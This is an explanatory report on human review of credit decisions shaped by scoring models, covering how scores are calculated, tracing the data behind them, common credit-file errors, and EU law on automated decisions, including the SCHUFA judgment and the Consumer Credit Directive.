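# Human review of AI-influenced credit decisions and the traceability of the data behind the score

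## How a credit score is made and used

A credit score is a number that ranks an applicant by estimated risk of not paying. Banks, phone companies and online shops use scores to decide whether to grant a loan, a card or a contract. Many scores come from credit bureaus, which collect data on people's debts and payments and sell reports and scores to lenders. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known bureau, has files on more than 68 million people, according to Hesse (2026) in *Neuer Schufa-Score*. In the United States, three companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep nationwide files. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that supervises them, describes how they keep these files in *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System*.

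An applicant who is refused credit partly because of a score may be entitled to a human review, in which a person with the authority and information to change the decision reconsiders it. The lender can grant the authority itself, but the information is harder to get because no single company involved holds all of it.

An invented applicant for a loan makes the chain easier to follow. The lender's model gives her a score of 560, on a scale where higher means safer. The lender's cut-off, the score below which it refuses, is 610. A reference applicant, equally invented and there only for comparison, scores 680. The model receives the same values for both of them except in three places:

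| Input | Applicant | Reference applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Reported defaults | 1 | 0 |
| Debts as a share of credit limits | 85% | 30% |
| Monthly income, estimated from bank transactions | 1,900 euros | 2,600 euros |

Each row is an input, a value about the applicant that the model receives. Software usually calculates an input from several source records, which are original entries such as individual bank transactions.

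### From the furnisher to the decision

The default reached the applicant's file through a furnisher, a business that reports data about people to a credit bureau. Furnishers include banks, mortgage servicers, student loan servicers and debt collectors, according to the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2017). SCHUFA gets data from more than 10,000 companies, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?* American furnishers report voluntarily, typically sending a monthly batch of updates with each account's balance, credit limit and payment status.

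SCHUFA sets conditions for reporting a default. Among other things, the customer must not dispute the debt and must have left it unpaid after at least two written reminders. The furnisher must have sent the first reminder at least four weeks before the report and warned the customer about the report. The furnisher normally keeps the invoice, the reminders and any letter of complaint, and sends the bureau a short entry. This is the first point at which a person can step in, because someone at the furnisher may notice that the customer disputes the bill and hold the report back.

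The bureau collects the entries from all furnishers in one file. SCHUFA adds entries from public registers of debtors and insolvencies, and records which companies have asked about the person. The bureau calculates its own score from the file and sells it. SCHUFA points out that banks use various data for a credit check, including its score.

The lender then adds what it knows or can find out. Under the European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive, it must now take income and regular expenses into account, as the German consumer federation vzbv (2024) explains. Bednarz and Przhedetsky, in *AI Opacity in the Financial Industry and How to Break It*, cite reports of lenders also using college grades and the time of day a person applied, and of Australians who blamed takeaway orders and media subscriptions for a refused loan. In the invented case, the lender sees the applicant's bank transactions.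 Software picks out the incoming payments that look like income and arrives at 1,900 euros a month.

The lender's model turns all this into a second score, here the 560. Lenders often include the bureau's score as an input to their own model. The invented lender uses the bureau's records but not its score, so that the default does not count twice. The European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), a summary of what 13 banks told its supervisors, found that most built their credit-scoring models in-house, often with data, risk engines or open-source code from outside.

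In the last step, the lender applies a rule and refuses the applicant for being 50 points below the cut-off. Rules can also apply without a score. While a default remains unpaid, SCHUFA calculates no score and tells the inquiring company only that the default exists, so the company has to decide in advance how to treat people with unpaid defaults.

Human involvement in credit decisions varies. The banks in the ECB workshops reported that their credit models support human decisions, except for small retail loans, which they often decide automatically. Larger and riskier applications got more human attention. At some banks, however, the "human in the loop" only explained the decision to customers who asked, which falls well short of a review. Cometa, in conference slides on supervision, similarly contrasts traditional banks, where expert judgement carries weight and decisions take days or weeks,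 with online "fintech" lenders, which decide in minutes and often involve staff only in escalated cases. If the invented applicant wanted a small consumer loan, quite possibly nobody looked at her file before the lender sent the refusal.

### Scorecards, boosted trees and neural networks

The lender's model may be a table of points or something far more complicated, which affects how easily anyone can work out the score of 560 from the three inputs.

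A scorecard is a table that assigns a fixed number of points to each range of an input's values, and the score is the total. SCHUFA's new score, introduced in March 2026, adds up points for twelve criteria and runs from 100 to 999. SCHUFA states that a person without any default gets 264 points for that criterion. A settled default reduces this to 100, which rises to 135 one year after settlement and to 152 after two. The age of the oldest bank contract is worth 0 to 69 points. Zero or one credit inquiry from outside banking in the past twelve months gives 99 points, and two give 71.

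Suppose someone settled a default 14 months ago, has a bank contract more than 20 years old and has caused two such inquiries. These three criteria yield 135 + 69 + 71 = 275 points. With no default on file, they would yield 264 + 69 + 71 = 404. The default lowers the score by 129 points, and would do so whatever else was in the file.

Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, show where such points come from. They took bureau data on 10,459 American customers who had requested a credit line secured on their home, and set out to predict who would fall more than 90 days behind within a 24-month period. First they cut each variable into ranges. Where the default rate did not move steadily in one direction from range to range, as happened with the months since the last missed payment, they merged neighbouring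 ranges by hand. Then they gave each range x a value called its weight of evidence:

WOE(x) = log( f(x|1) / f(x|0) )

Here f(x|1) and f(x|0) are the shares of the two outcome groups, those who fell behind and those who did not, that land in the range. A logistic regression, a standard method that estimates the odds of an outcome from a weighted sum, then combined 16 of these variables. Finally Bücker and colleagues rescaled the result so that a score of 500 stands for odds of 50 to 1 that the customer pays, and every 20 points more double the odds:

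score = 500 + 20 × log₂(odds / 50)

On this scale, a score of 520 means odds of repayment of 100 to 1, and 480 means 25 to 1. The scale is a convention, so a score of 560 may represent different risks at two lenders. A reviewer who sees only the number learns very little from it.

A boosted-tree model also adds up numbers, but they come from decision trees. A tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant uses more than 80% of her credit limits and, if so, whether her income is below 2,000 euros. Each path through the questions ends in a small number to add or subtract. The training procedure builds one tree, measures the errors that remain, builds another tree to reduce them, and repeats, often for hundreds of trees. As a result, no fixed number of points is attached to the applicant's 85% credit use. In one tree it may lower her score only because her income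 is under 2,000 euros, and in another only because she also has a default.

A neural network mixes the inputs further. It multiplies them by weights, adds the results, applies a nonlinear function to each sum and passes the output to another layer, which does the same. After a layer or two, no single weight corresponds only to income or only to the default.

Lenders have a reason to use complex models. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explaining Explainability* that simple models sort borrowers coarsely, so people with quite different risks get similar scores. Complex models can pick up combinations of factors that count in favour of a young borrower or a recent migrant with a short credit history. Logistic regression was still the industry's standard method when Bücker and colleagues wrote in 2020. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI’s impact on banking*, found that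 the banks in the ECB workshops mainly used models based on decision trees for credit scoring and kept neural networks mostly for detecting fraud. They caution against generalising from these 13 banks, all of which had already reported using AI.

### Two kinds of black box

A black-box model is one where people cannot directly follow how inputs become a score. Bednarz and Przhedetsky distinguish two reasons for this. The model may be technically hard to explain, or the company may deliberately withhold the explanation. Disclosure solves only the problem of secrecy. A secret scorecard might be simple enough to check by hand if its owner disclosed the table, but a boosted-tree model remains hard to follow even for the lender's own staff, who can see all the code.

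Companies that publish some information about how they calculate scores often keep other details secret. The American scoring company FICO names the five categories that enter its scores and gives the weight of each. But Bednarz and Przhedetsky note that it does not reveal what counts as good or bad behaviour within a category such as payment history. Georgetown University's *Credit Reporting* (2025) describes American scores as the product of proprietary algorithms, and finds that many people have no clear idea how their conduct affects their scores.

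Critics long called SCHUFA's older scores a black box as well, according to ntv's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?* (2026), which covers a case where Germany's Federal Court of Justice examined how much SCHUFA had to explain. Even the number of criteria is uncertain from outside, since Hesse gives about 100 and IamExpat gives 250. *Schufa* (Schaaf, 2026) reports that since 20 November 2026 SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most.

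Publishing the points behind the new score ends the secrecy for that product only. SCHUFA said about 25% of its score customers already used it and expected about 50% to do so by the end of 2026. The six older scores for particular industries remain available until the end of 2028. Hesse, citing research by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, also reports that there is a separate score for mortgages, which lenders request about 300 times a week, and that some large customers can obtain further data from a pool of 40 criteria. SCHUFA answers that it never promised to offer only one score. Even so, the points that an applicant looks up and brings to the lender may belong to a score the lender did not use.

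A model can be both complex and secret, for instance when a bank licenses a boosted-tree model from a vendor that keeps the details confidential. The bank's reviewer then knows little more than the applicant about how the model produced the score.

### Tracing a decision back to its data

Traceability is the ability to follow a credit decision back through the score, the model version that calculated it, and the inputs it used, to each source record and the furnisher that supplied it. This is separate from the black-box problem discussed so far, which concerns what the model does with its inputs.

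For the invented applicant the decision is the refusal, at 560 points against a cut-off of 610. The model version is the exact edition of the lender's model that ran that day. It needs recording because a later edition may give a different score on the same data. (None of the banks in the ECB workshops let a model go on learning after deployment, Singh and colleagues report, so at least the version stays fixed until someone replaces it.) From there the chain divides, one branch for each input:

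| Input | Source records | Who supplied them |
|---|---|---|
| One reported default | One entry in the bureau's file | The company that reported the default |
| Debts at 85% of credit limits | The balance and the limit of each account in the bureau's file | Every lender that reported one of the accounts |
| Monthly income of 1,900 euros | Incoming payments on her bank account | Her bank |

Her bank is technically not a furnisher, because her transactions go to the lender rather than to a bureau, but it is also a source of the data behind the score. The default is easy to trace because it comes from one record held by one company. The 85% figure depends on several accounts, and an outdated limit on any of them distorts it. The income figure depends on a judgement about which payments count as income, so it can be wrong even if every transaction is right. When a model works on raw transactions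 or text, it can be difficult even to identify the separate inputs.

Knowing how a model weighs its inputs does not make a decision traceable. SCHUFA's table shows that a freshly settled default is worth 164 points less than a clean record, but not whether the company that reported the default sent the second reminder. A reviewer would have to ask that company. Conversely, a lender might use a neural network that no one can follow and still log every input, along with the records and suppliers behind it. Its reviewer could find out that one of the credit limits was two years out of date, but could not say why the 85% weighed so heavily.

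Banks seem better at explaining how their AI systems weigh data than at tracing where the data came from. Most banks in the ECB workshops said they could explain in detail how their AI systems reach decisions, but only a few reported that they effectively apply data management standards in practice and adapt them to AI models. This evidence is indirect, because the standards cover more than the origin of each record and the banks were describing themselves. Still, a bank without such standards will struggle to trace an income figure of 1,900 euros back to the payments behind it.

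## What a reviewer can check with and without the source data

Suppose the lender refuses two applicants and shows its reviewer only their score of 560 and the cut-off of 610. One applicant left a bill unpaid. The other shares a name with someone who did, and the bureau put the entry in the wrong file. The reviewer has no reason to treat them differently. He can uphold both refusals, which repeats what the software did, or approve both, which in effect lowers the cut-off by 50 points for anyone who asks for a review. Lowering it might be a sensible lending policy, but in either case he has not examined the applications.

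Showing the reviewer the three inputs as well, with the number of points each one subtracted, helps because he then knows that the default matters and can ask about it. But the model subtracts as many points for a false default as for a true one, so the explanation is the same for both applicants. To tell them apart, he needs the source record, and often the invoice or contract that the furnisher keeps. Traceability matters because, except by luck, a reviewer can reverse a wrong refusal only if he can see something that distinguishes it from a correct one.

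### Five kinds of error

The table lists five kinds of error that could explain the invented applicant's refusal. Nothing so far shows that any of the examples applies to her.

| Kind of error | Possible example | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False record | She paid the bill, or never owed it | The contract, the invoice, proof of payment |
| Record about someone else | The debtor has the same name | Date of birth, address and signature on the contract |
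| Outdated record | A bank has raised her credit limit since it last reported | A current account statement |
| Wrong calculation of an input | The software missed a second salary among her incoming payments | The transactions, and a new calculation from them |
| Poor inference from correct data | 1,900 euros is right for the months examined, but she usually earns more | A longer run of transactions, her savings, her own explanation |

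A credit record can be false even when the companies that exchange it hold matching data. *Credit Checkup* (2024), by the American organisation Consumer Reports, describes *Sessa v. TransUnion*, in which a woman sued over an entry stating that she owed almost $20,000 on a car lease. She argued that the lease did not require this payment. TransUnion answered that it had accurately passed on what the company financing the lease had reported. A reviewer who compared the two companies' data would have found that they agreed, and would have had to read the lease to find the mistake. An explanation of a scoring model could not have exposed it, because the model uses the entry without checking it.

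Bureaus also file correct records under the wrong person. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) explains that many records arrive with a missing or mistyped Social Security number, so the bureaus accept a record whose number does not match if the other details match well enough. People who have similar names, or who lived at the same address at different times, can end up sharing a file. One volunteer told Consumer Reports that Experian had asked, as an identity check, about an ex-husband and his wife. A date of birth or an old address may be enough to expose such a mix-up, but the model's weights cannot expose it because they do not depend on whose default it is.

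Fraud is harder to check because a reviewer can have all the records and still face a dispute about what they prove. In one case, an employee opened a credit card in the name of their employer, Milgram, and paid the bills from Milgram's bank accounts. The bank, JPMorgan Chase, took the regular payments as a sign that the employee had authority to use the card, and it held Milgram responsible despite the employee's criminal conviction. In 2023 an appeals court found that the bank had investigated reasonably.

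An outdated record was often true when the furnisher sent it. A reviewer can sometimes catch it from the date alone, as with debts more than seven years old, which American law bars from credit reports. An old figure is harder to notice when it is part of a ratio. Suppose the invented applicant owes 8,500 euros on reported limits of 10,000 euros, which gives the 85%. If one bank has since raised her limit by 2,500 euros, the true figure is 8,500 / 12,500, or 68%. An explanation of the model would show only that heavy use of credit lowered her score. To find the mistake, the reviewer would need the balance, limit and reporting date of each account.

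A calculation error can make a score wrong even when every source record is correct. The CFPB found in its *Consent Order* (2025) that Equifax made a faulty code change in March 2022. Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. For about three weeks, its software calculated some date-dependent inputs, such as whether a person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, from a fixed date instead of the current one. More than 600,000 people got scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax had earlier reported that fewer than 300,000 people's scores shifted by at least 25 points, but that count may include scores that went up.

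An industry source cited in the trade magazine National Mortgage Professional (*Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores*) said Equifax had told lenders that the age of a person's oldest account was among the inputs that might be wrong, but that the underlying credit data were unaffected. If an account was opened in January 2012, and the software used a fixed date of January 2020 (invented for illustration) in place of the current date, it would have calculated the account's age in spring 2022 as eight years instead of ten. A reviewer who looked up the account would have found the correct opening date, and would have caught the error only by recalculating the age. An applicant might also have caught it if the lender's explanation had listed the input values as well as the points.

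Coding errors can also distort counts. In the same month, according to the CFPB, another coding error at Equifax duplicated disputed collection entries in 46,400 files, so one debt could look like two.

An explanation of the model is really useful for only one kind of error, poor inference. *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (International Banker, 2026) describes how a lender's software may condense twelve months of bank transactions into a few inputs, such as average income, how much it fluctuates and how often the account is overdrawn. These inputs may all be correct and still misrepresent a self-employed person whose income is uneven but who keeps a reserve and pays every bill. If the reviewer learns that fluctuating income greatly lowered her score, he can ask how she gets through the quiet months. He needs facts that never entered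 the model, such as the size of her reserve, and tracing the inputs would only confirm that the figures are right.

For the other four kinds, an explanation can at most show the reviewer where to look first. If the default lowered the applicant's score far more than the income figure did, the reviewer should start with the default.

### How often credit files are wrong

The value of checking the source data depends on how often credit files are wrong. The most careful measurement is a 2012 FTC study of 1,001 Americans, which Congress required. The researchers drew a list of 174,680 people from a large random sample provided by the three bureaus. Because pilot studies had shown that people with low scores were less likely to volunteer and more likely to have errors that mattered, the researchers sent proportionally more invitations to people with below-average scores and offered them $75 instead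 of $25. They adjusted the invitations over ten rounds of mailing until the participants resembled the list in score, age, gender and region.

A researcher then went through all three credit reports with each participant by phone. The FTC called an error material if it concerned information that FICO uses to calculate its scores. When a participant pointed to such an error, the researcher drafted a dispute letter, which the participant signed and sent to the bureau. At least eight weeks later, the researchers pulled the disputed reports again, and FICO calculated how any changes affected the score.

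| Result | Participants | Share of all 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged a material error in at least one report | 262 | 26% |
| A bureau changed at least one report | 206 | 21% |
| At least one score changed | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | 52 | 5% |

CDIA, the bureaus' trade association, stresses that "just" 5% had errors that could have made credit more expensive. The last row is also the most relevant for a reviewer, because correcting an entry gives no reason to reverse a refusal if the applicant still falls short. But a reviewer mostly meets people who think something is wrong, and 20% of the 262 participants who alleged an error moved to a better tier.

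The 206 changed reports are only a rough guide to the number of real errors. Bureaus must delete entries they cannot verify, and some of those may be true. On the other hand, 56 participants who disputed an entry got no change, and another 109 got only some of the changes they asked for. About a year later, the researchers interviewed 121 people with unresolved disputes, of whom 37 had come to accept the bureau's version and 84 still thought it was wrong. People who already suspected an error may also have been more willing to take part, and matching by score and age would not correct for that.

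Over 80% of disputes about debts in collection alleged that the debt was not the participant's, compared with about 35% of disputes about ordinary accounts. Some participants may not have recognised a genuine debt under a collector's name, but mix-ups and fraud probably explain some of these disputes. The study design did not show whether the furnisher or the bureau had made a given mistake, which a reviewer would want to know to get it corrected at its source.

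Consumer Reports' 2024 figures are much higher but are much weaker evidence about the general population. The organisation recruited people from its earlier projects, through social media advertisements, and through text messages that a partner organisation, WorkMoney, sent to its members. Of the 4,308 people who answered, about 3,250 had checked a credit report. Of those, 44% said they had found an error, and 27% said they had found one about a debt. Nobody verified the errors, and many concerned a misspelt name or an old address, which need not affect a score. Almost 35% of respondents had household incomes under $20,000, so the sample was much poorer than the country as a whole.

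How an organisation recruits people seems to make a large difference to how many report errors. Ejaz (2021) told a committee of Congress about an earlier round in which nearly 6,000 volunteers checked their reports and only 11% found wrong information about an account. The partnership with WorkMoney brought in different people, which may explain much of the rise, though files could also have become that much worse in three years. In the organisation's nationally representative surveys, 12% of people who had ever checked their report said in January 2021 that they had found errors, and 11% said so in October 2023. These surveys may well undercount errors because they relied on people's memory of checks they had made unprompted.

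Complaint counts are the newest figures and the hardest to interpret. The CFPB received about 5.8 million complaints about credit and other consumer reports in 2025, up from somewhat more than 150,000 in 2019, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). The most common subject was incorrect information. Companies closed 40% of the complaints with what the CFPB calls non-monetary relief, which includes corrections to a report, and 51% with only an explanation. But one person can account for several complaints, by naming up to four companies in a single submission or by submitting again later. Credit repair firms, which charge people to get negative entries removed, also file complaints in bulk, and AI tools make this easier. The CFPB now warns that it cannot rely on the complaints to show what consumers experience.

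Since February 2026, the CFPB has told people to dispute an error with the credit bureau before complaining to the CFPB. The National Association of Consumer Advocates criticized this as an obstacle for people who need help in *Trump-Vought Consumer Financial Protection Bureau takes steps* (2026). The extra step could itself reduce complaints, so a fall in complaints in 2026 would not show that credit files had improved.

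When people complain about an error they say they have already disputed, the three big bureaus can record whether the first investigation found a mistake by the furnisher. Only Equifax recorded any such mistakes between January 2024 and June 2025, according to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025).

The FTC's figures remain the best basis for estimating how often credit reports contain errors. In 2012 about one American in five had an entry that a bureau changed after a dispute, and about one in twenty had an error serious enough to put them in a worse risk tier. Dispute procedures have changed since then, and other countries have different rules for reporting debts, so the rates today or elsewhere could be higher or lower. The figures also leave out wrong calculations, poor inferences and mistakes in the lender's own data, none of which a person can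 find by reading a credit report.

### Could a reviewer manage without the source data?

A reviewer can avoid tracing the data by ignoring the score and assessing the applicant afresh, as loan officers did with payslips and bank statements long before machine learning. The applicant wants a loan and may not care why a model gave her 560. If she can show a steady job, savings and years of rent paid on time, the reviewer can approve her without understanding the model or correcting anyone's database. This would often be quicker than tracing records through three companies. It would also avoid wrong calculations and poor inferences in the model's inputs, because the reviewer would not use them.

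A fresh assessment works as long as it does not reuse the bad record. Suppose the hypothetical applicant brings payslips for 2,600 euros a month. The reviewer accepts them, then orders a new report from the bureau, sees the default and refuses her again. He has corrected her income but has not checked the default. A report from a second bureau may not help, because the same furnisher may have sent both bureaus the same entry. The reviewer also needs a reason to disregard the default, since a real unpaid debt is relevant to whether she will repay.

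Asking the bureau to confirm the entry may not verify it either. The CFPB found that for most disputes about debts, Equifax sent the furnisher a form with one or two numeric codes and any documents from the consumer. The furnisher answered with a two-digit code, and in the vast majority of cases Equifax accepted the answer without any review, even when it held documents that contradicted the answer. A deleted debt could also return to the file when a new collector bought and reported it. This seems to be rare. After a year, the FTC rechecked 202 people whose reports had been corrected and found that a deleted item had reappeared for two of them.

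A statistician might object that a lender should test its model on many cases and then trust it in each, because the training and test data already include bad records. If some reported defaults are false, people with a default on file will repay somewhat more often than if all the defaults were real, and the model will learn to penalise defaults a little less. Its predictions can then be right on average despite the errors, and a reviewer who overrides them one by one may do worse.

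A model can predict a group's average risk correctly and still be wrong about some people in the group. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people have a reported default but only 950 of them really defaulted. If 20% of the 950 (190 people) and 4% of the other 50 (2 people) fail to repay a new loan, the rate for the whole group is 19.2%. A model that predicts 19.2% for everyone passes a test on the group perfectly, but it overstates the risk for those 50 people almost fivefold. An applicant who asks for a review wants to know whether she is one of the 50, and testing on the whole group cannot show that.

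Errors are probably more common among refused applicants than among scored consumers as a whole. The FTC's pilot studies found more material errors among people with low scores, who are also the people lenders refuse. A good model can also receive bad inputs after it has passed its tests. During the 2022 coding error at Equifax, the scoring formulas had not changed, but the software fed them wrong values for some people. According to Equifax, most scores did not shift.

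Two models that do about equally well overall can also disagree about a particular person. In *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso describe training two boosted-tree models on data from LendingClub, an American platform for loans between individuals. They left one unconstrained and required important inputs in the other to affect risk in one sensible direction, so that a higher income, for instance, could never raise the predicted risk. The constrained model was slightly less accurate, differing only in the second decimal place. But its individual predictions were closer to the middle, and it gave higher risk estimates to some borrowers whom the first model had rated as low risk, often younger people with higher incomes.

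Testing is still necessary, because a reviewer cannot learn from one file whether reported defaults predict anything. The statistician is also right that the lender need not trace every application. It could keep the ability to trace any application and use it when someone contests a refusal.

The LendingClub experiment supports another objection, that a lender could remove the need for tracing by using a model simple enough for people to follow. If constraints reduce accuracy so little, the lender gives up little by choosing a model that behaves predictably, although de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso warn that even small differences can be expensive in credit scoring. With a scorecard, the reviewer can also add up every point by hand. So can the applicant, who may notice at once that the lender has counted a default she knows nothing about.

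This improvement addresses how the model weighs its inputs, but the inputs can still be wrong. In both LendingClub models, one of the most important inputs was the borrower's FICO score, and a simpler model that uses this score inherits any errors in the bureau file behind it. Likewise, a person can see from SCHUFA's published table how many points she lost for a default, but not whether the debt was hers.

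## When the applicant is owed a human review in Europe

In the European Union, either of two laws can give an applicant the right to have a person reconsider a refusal. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers important decisions of any kind that software makes alone. Article 18 of the new Consumer Credit Directive covers consumer loans, and applies whenever automated processing is part of the assessment. A third law, the AI Act, regulates how lenders supervise their models, but its main duties for credit scoring do not apply until December 2027.

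Assume that the invented applicant wanted a small consumer loan, and that the lender's software refused her before any employee had seen her file.

### Decisions that software takes alone

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly" affects them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), derived three conditions from this wording. The case must involve a decision, software must have made that decision alone, and the effects on the person must be legal or similarly significant.

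A refused loan easily meets the last condition. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes a legal effect as a change in a person's rights or contracts, such as a cancelled contract. A refusal changes no existing contract, but the GDPR's preamble gives the "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as an example of a decision that Article 22 covers.

Whether a decision is solely automated depends on what happens before it takes effect. If an employee hears from the applicant only afterwards, the decision is still solely automated. This would be the case at those banks in the ECB workshops where the "human in the loop" only explained decisions to customers who asked.

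The CJEU reads Article 22 as a prohibition, which binds the lender even if no applicant invokes it. The lender may still let software decide if the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, EU or national law authorises it, or the applicant has given explicit consent. Necessity is open to argument because an employee could have read the file instead. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) says that, at present, an equally effective human alternative can count against a company that claims necessity. A lender that handles thousands of small loans would presumably answer that employees are too slow and expensive to be equally effective.

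If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must itself provide suitable safeguards. The CJEU held that these must include the same three rights, as well as a duty to minimise errors and correct inaccurate data. So software may lawfully refuse an applicant, but she can then demand that a person reconsider.

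Article 22 does not specify what the lender's reviewer must be able to see. Article 15 separately entitles the applicant to information about the logic of the decision, but it is designed for her needs, not the reviewer's.

### Why a bureau's score can itself be the decision

A lender refused a loan to the woman the CJEU calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

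In October 2018 she complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She challenged the rejection before the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself count as a decision under Article 22, even though another company grants or refuses the loan. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

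The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges thought the concept broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low, so the score affected OQ significantly even though SCHUFA never dealt with her application.

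The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation of the logic from the bureau, because the bureau would not have made the decision. She could demand one from the lender if the refusal was automated, but the lender generally would not have the information. The judgment prevents bureaus and lenders from using this division of labour to avoid Article 22.

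As a result, a bureau whose customers rely strongly on its scores needs one of the three exceptions, as a lender does. In Germany, the obvious candidate for an exception was section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which lets companies use scores under certain conditions. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this was enough, because the section regulates the use of a score and not its calculation. The CJEU left the question to that court but added that SCHUFA would be breaching the prohibition if it had no valid legal basis.

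For someone in OQ's position, the judgment can create a right to human intervention at the bureau as well as at the lender. Having both is useful because the lender's reviewer, who can grant the loan, may see only the score. The bureau's reviewer cannot grant the loan but can look up the reported default and ask the furnisher about it.

The judgment's scope depends on what "strongly" means, and the CJEU set no threshold. The court relied on a finding that low scores led to refusal in almost all cases. A lender that feeds the bureau's score into its own model alongside thirty other inputs might refuse far fewer people because of it. The bureau may not know how each of its customers uses the score. In the invented case, the 560 comes from the lender's own model, so this question does not arise and the applicant's claim under Article 22 is against the lender.

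### The employee who only confirms

A lender that finds these duties burdensome could have an employee confirm every refusal. If a human makes the decision, it is not solely automated, and the prohibition and its safeguards no longer apply. If an employee confirms 200 refusals in a seven-hour day, on a screen that shows the score and the cut-off, each one gets about two minutes, which is not enough time to trace a default to the company that reported it.

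Europe's data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in guidelines adopted in 2017. Rijo quotes their requirement that human involvement be meaningful and "not a token review". An employee who confirms every score does not take the decision outside Article 22, even if the lender describes this step as human review.

Recognising a token review is harder. In draft guidance from March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority proposed that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must use that authority when a case warrants it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Dutch advice on automated decisions by public bodies, on the website of the country's senate, the Eerste Kamer (2024), focuses on the knowledge of the official handling a case, who has to understand how the automated process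 works and how it shapes the final decision.

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber 824,990,000 euros, about 1.85% of its worldwide turnover in 2025. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. It suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud, and low ratings could lead to suspension or permanent removal. The case began when a human rights organisation complained to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of 171 French drivers. According to CNIL's summary, *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". Suspended or removed drivers could not earn money through Uber, so the effects of these decisions were clearly significant.

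Uber is appealing the decision. It told Sterling (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that its policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to object. The timing of such reviews affects whether they help Uber. The Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have looked at the decisions first. A review after an account is suspended can be one of the required safeguards, but it does not make the original decision a human one.

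The authority found no human involvement at all, so the fine gives little guidance on how much is enough. An earlier case against Uber is more helpful. Four drivers had challenged the deactivation of their accounts for suspected fraud, and Uber argued that employees had reviewed the cases. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in April 2023 the court looked at what those employees had done and found the reviews no more than a symbolic act. Turki adds that for three of the drivers, Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome, and had not heard the drivers' side.

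The court expected Uber to prove that its reviews were real. A lender in the same position would need evidence of what its employees saw and how often they changed a result. If they reversed none of 10,000 decisions, the reviews could still have been real, since the model might have been right each time. But the lender would then need other evidence, such as questions its employees had asked or documents they had obtained, and the employee with two minutes and two numbers would leave none.

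The SCHUFA judgment narrows the loophole further. If a lender's employees confirm whatever a bureau's score suggests, the bureau's calculation may be the automated decision. It is less clear whether this reasoning extends to a score that the lender calculates itself. The CJEU was concerned about a gap in protection when one company calculates the score and another decides on the loan, but here the lender does both. The hypothetical applicant would therefore have to show that the employee's confirmation was only a formality, or rely on the Consumer Credit Directive.

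### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Article 22 would become a list of conditions under which companies may make automated decisions. The text would also clarify that a company can meet the necessity condition even if a human could have made the decision.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would replace a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to Turki, researchers commissioned by the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposal to the older Uber case and concluded that Uber could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers. A lender could argue the same about automated scoring. It would still need meaningful human involvement to stay outside Article 22 altogether, but it would have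 less reason to provide that involvement.

The amendment is not law and may never be, so Article 22 applies as it stands until the EU adopts a new text. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February, after which the two institutions can negotiate. The change could return in those negotiations even if the Council leaves it out.

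### Consumer loans since November 2026

Under Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, a consumer can request human intervention if the lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. This right applies even if an employee reviewed the application thoroughly and made the final decision.

The consumer then has the right to:

- obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
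- express her own point of view;
- have the lender review both the assessment and the decision.

A lender therefore cannot avoid this article by having an employee confirm 200 refusals a day. The right to a review applies even when a careful loan officer spends an hour on an application and consults a score. Since most lenders use some kind of score, nearly every consumer who is refused a loan should be able to ask for a review.

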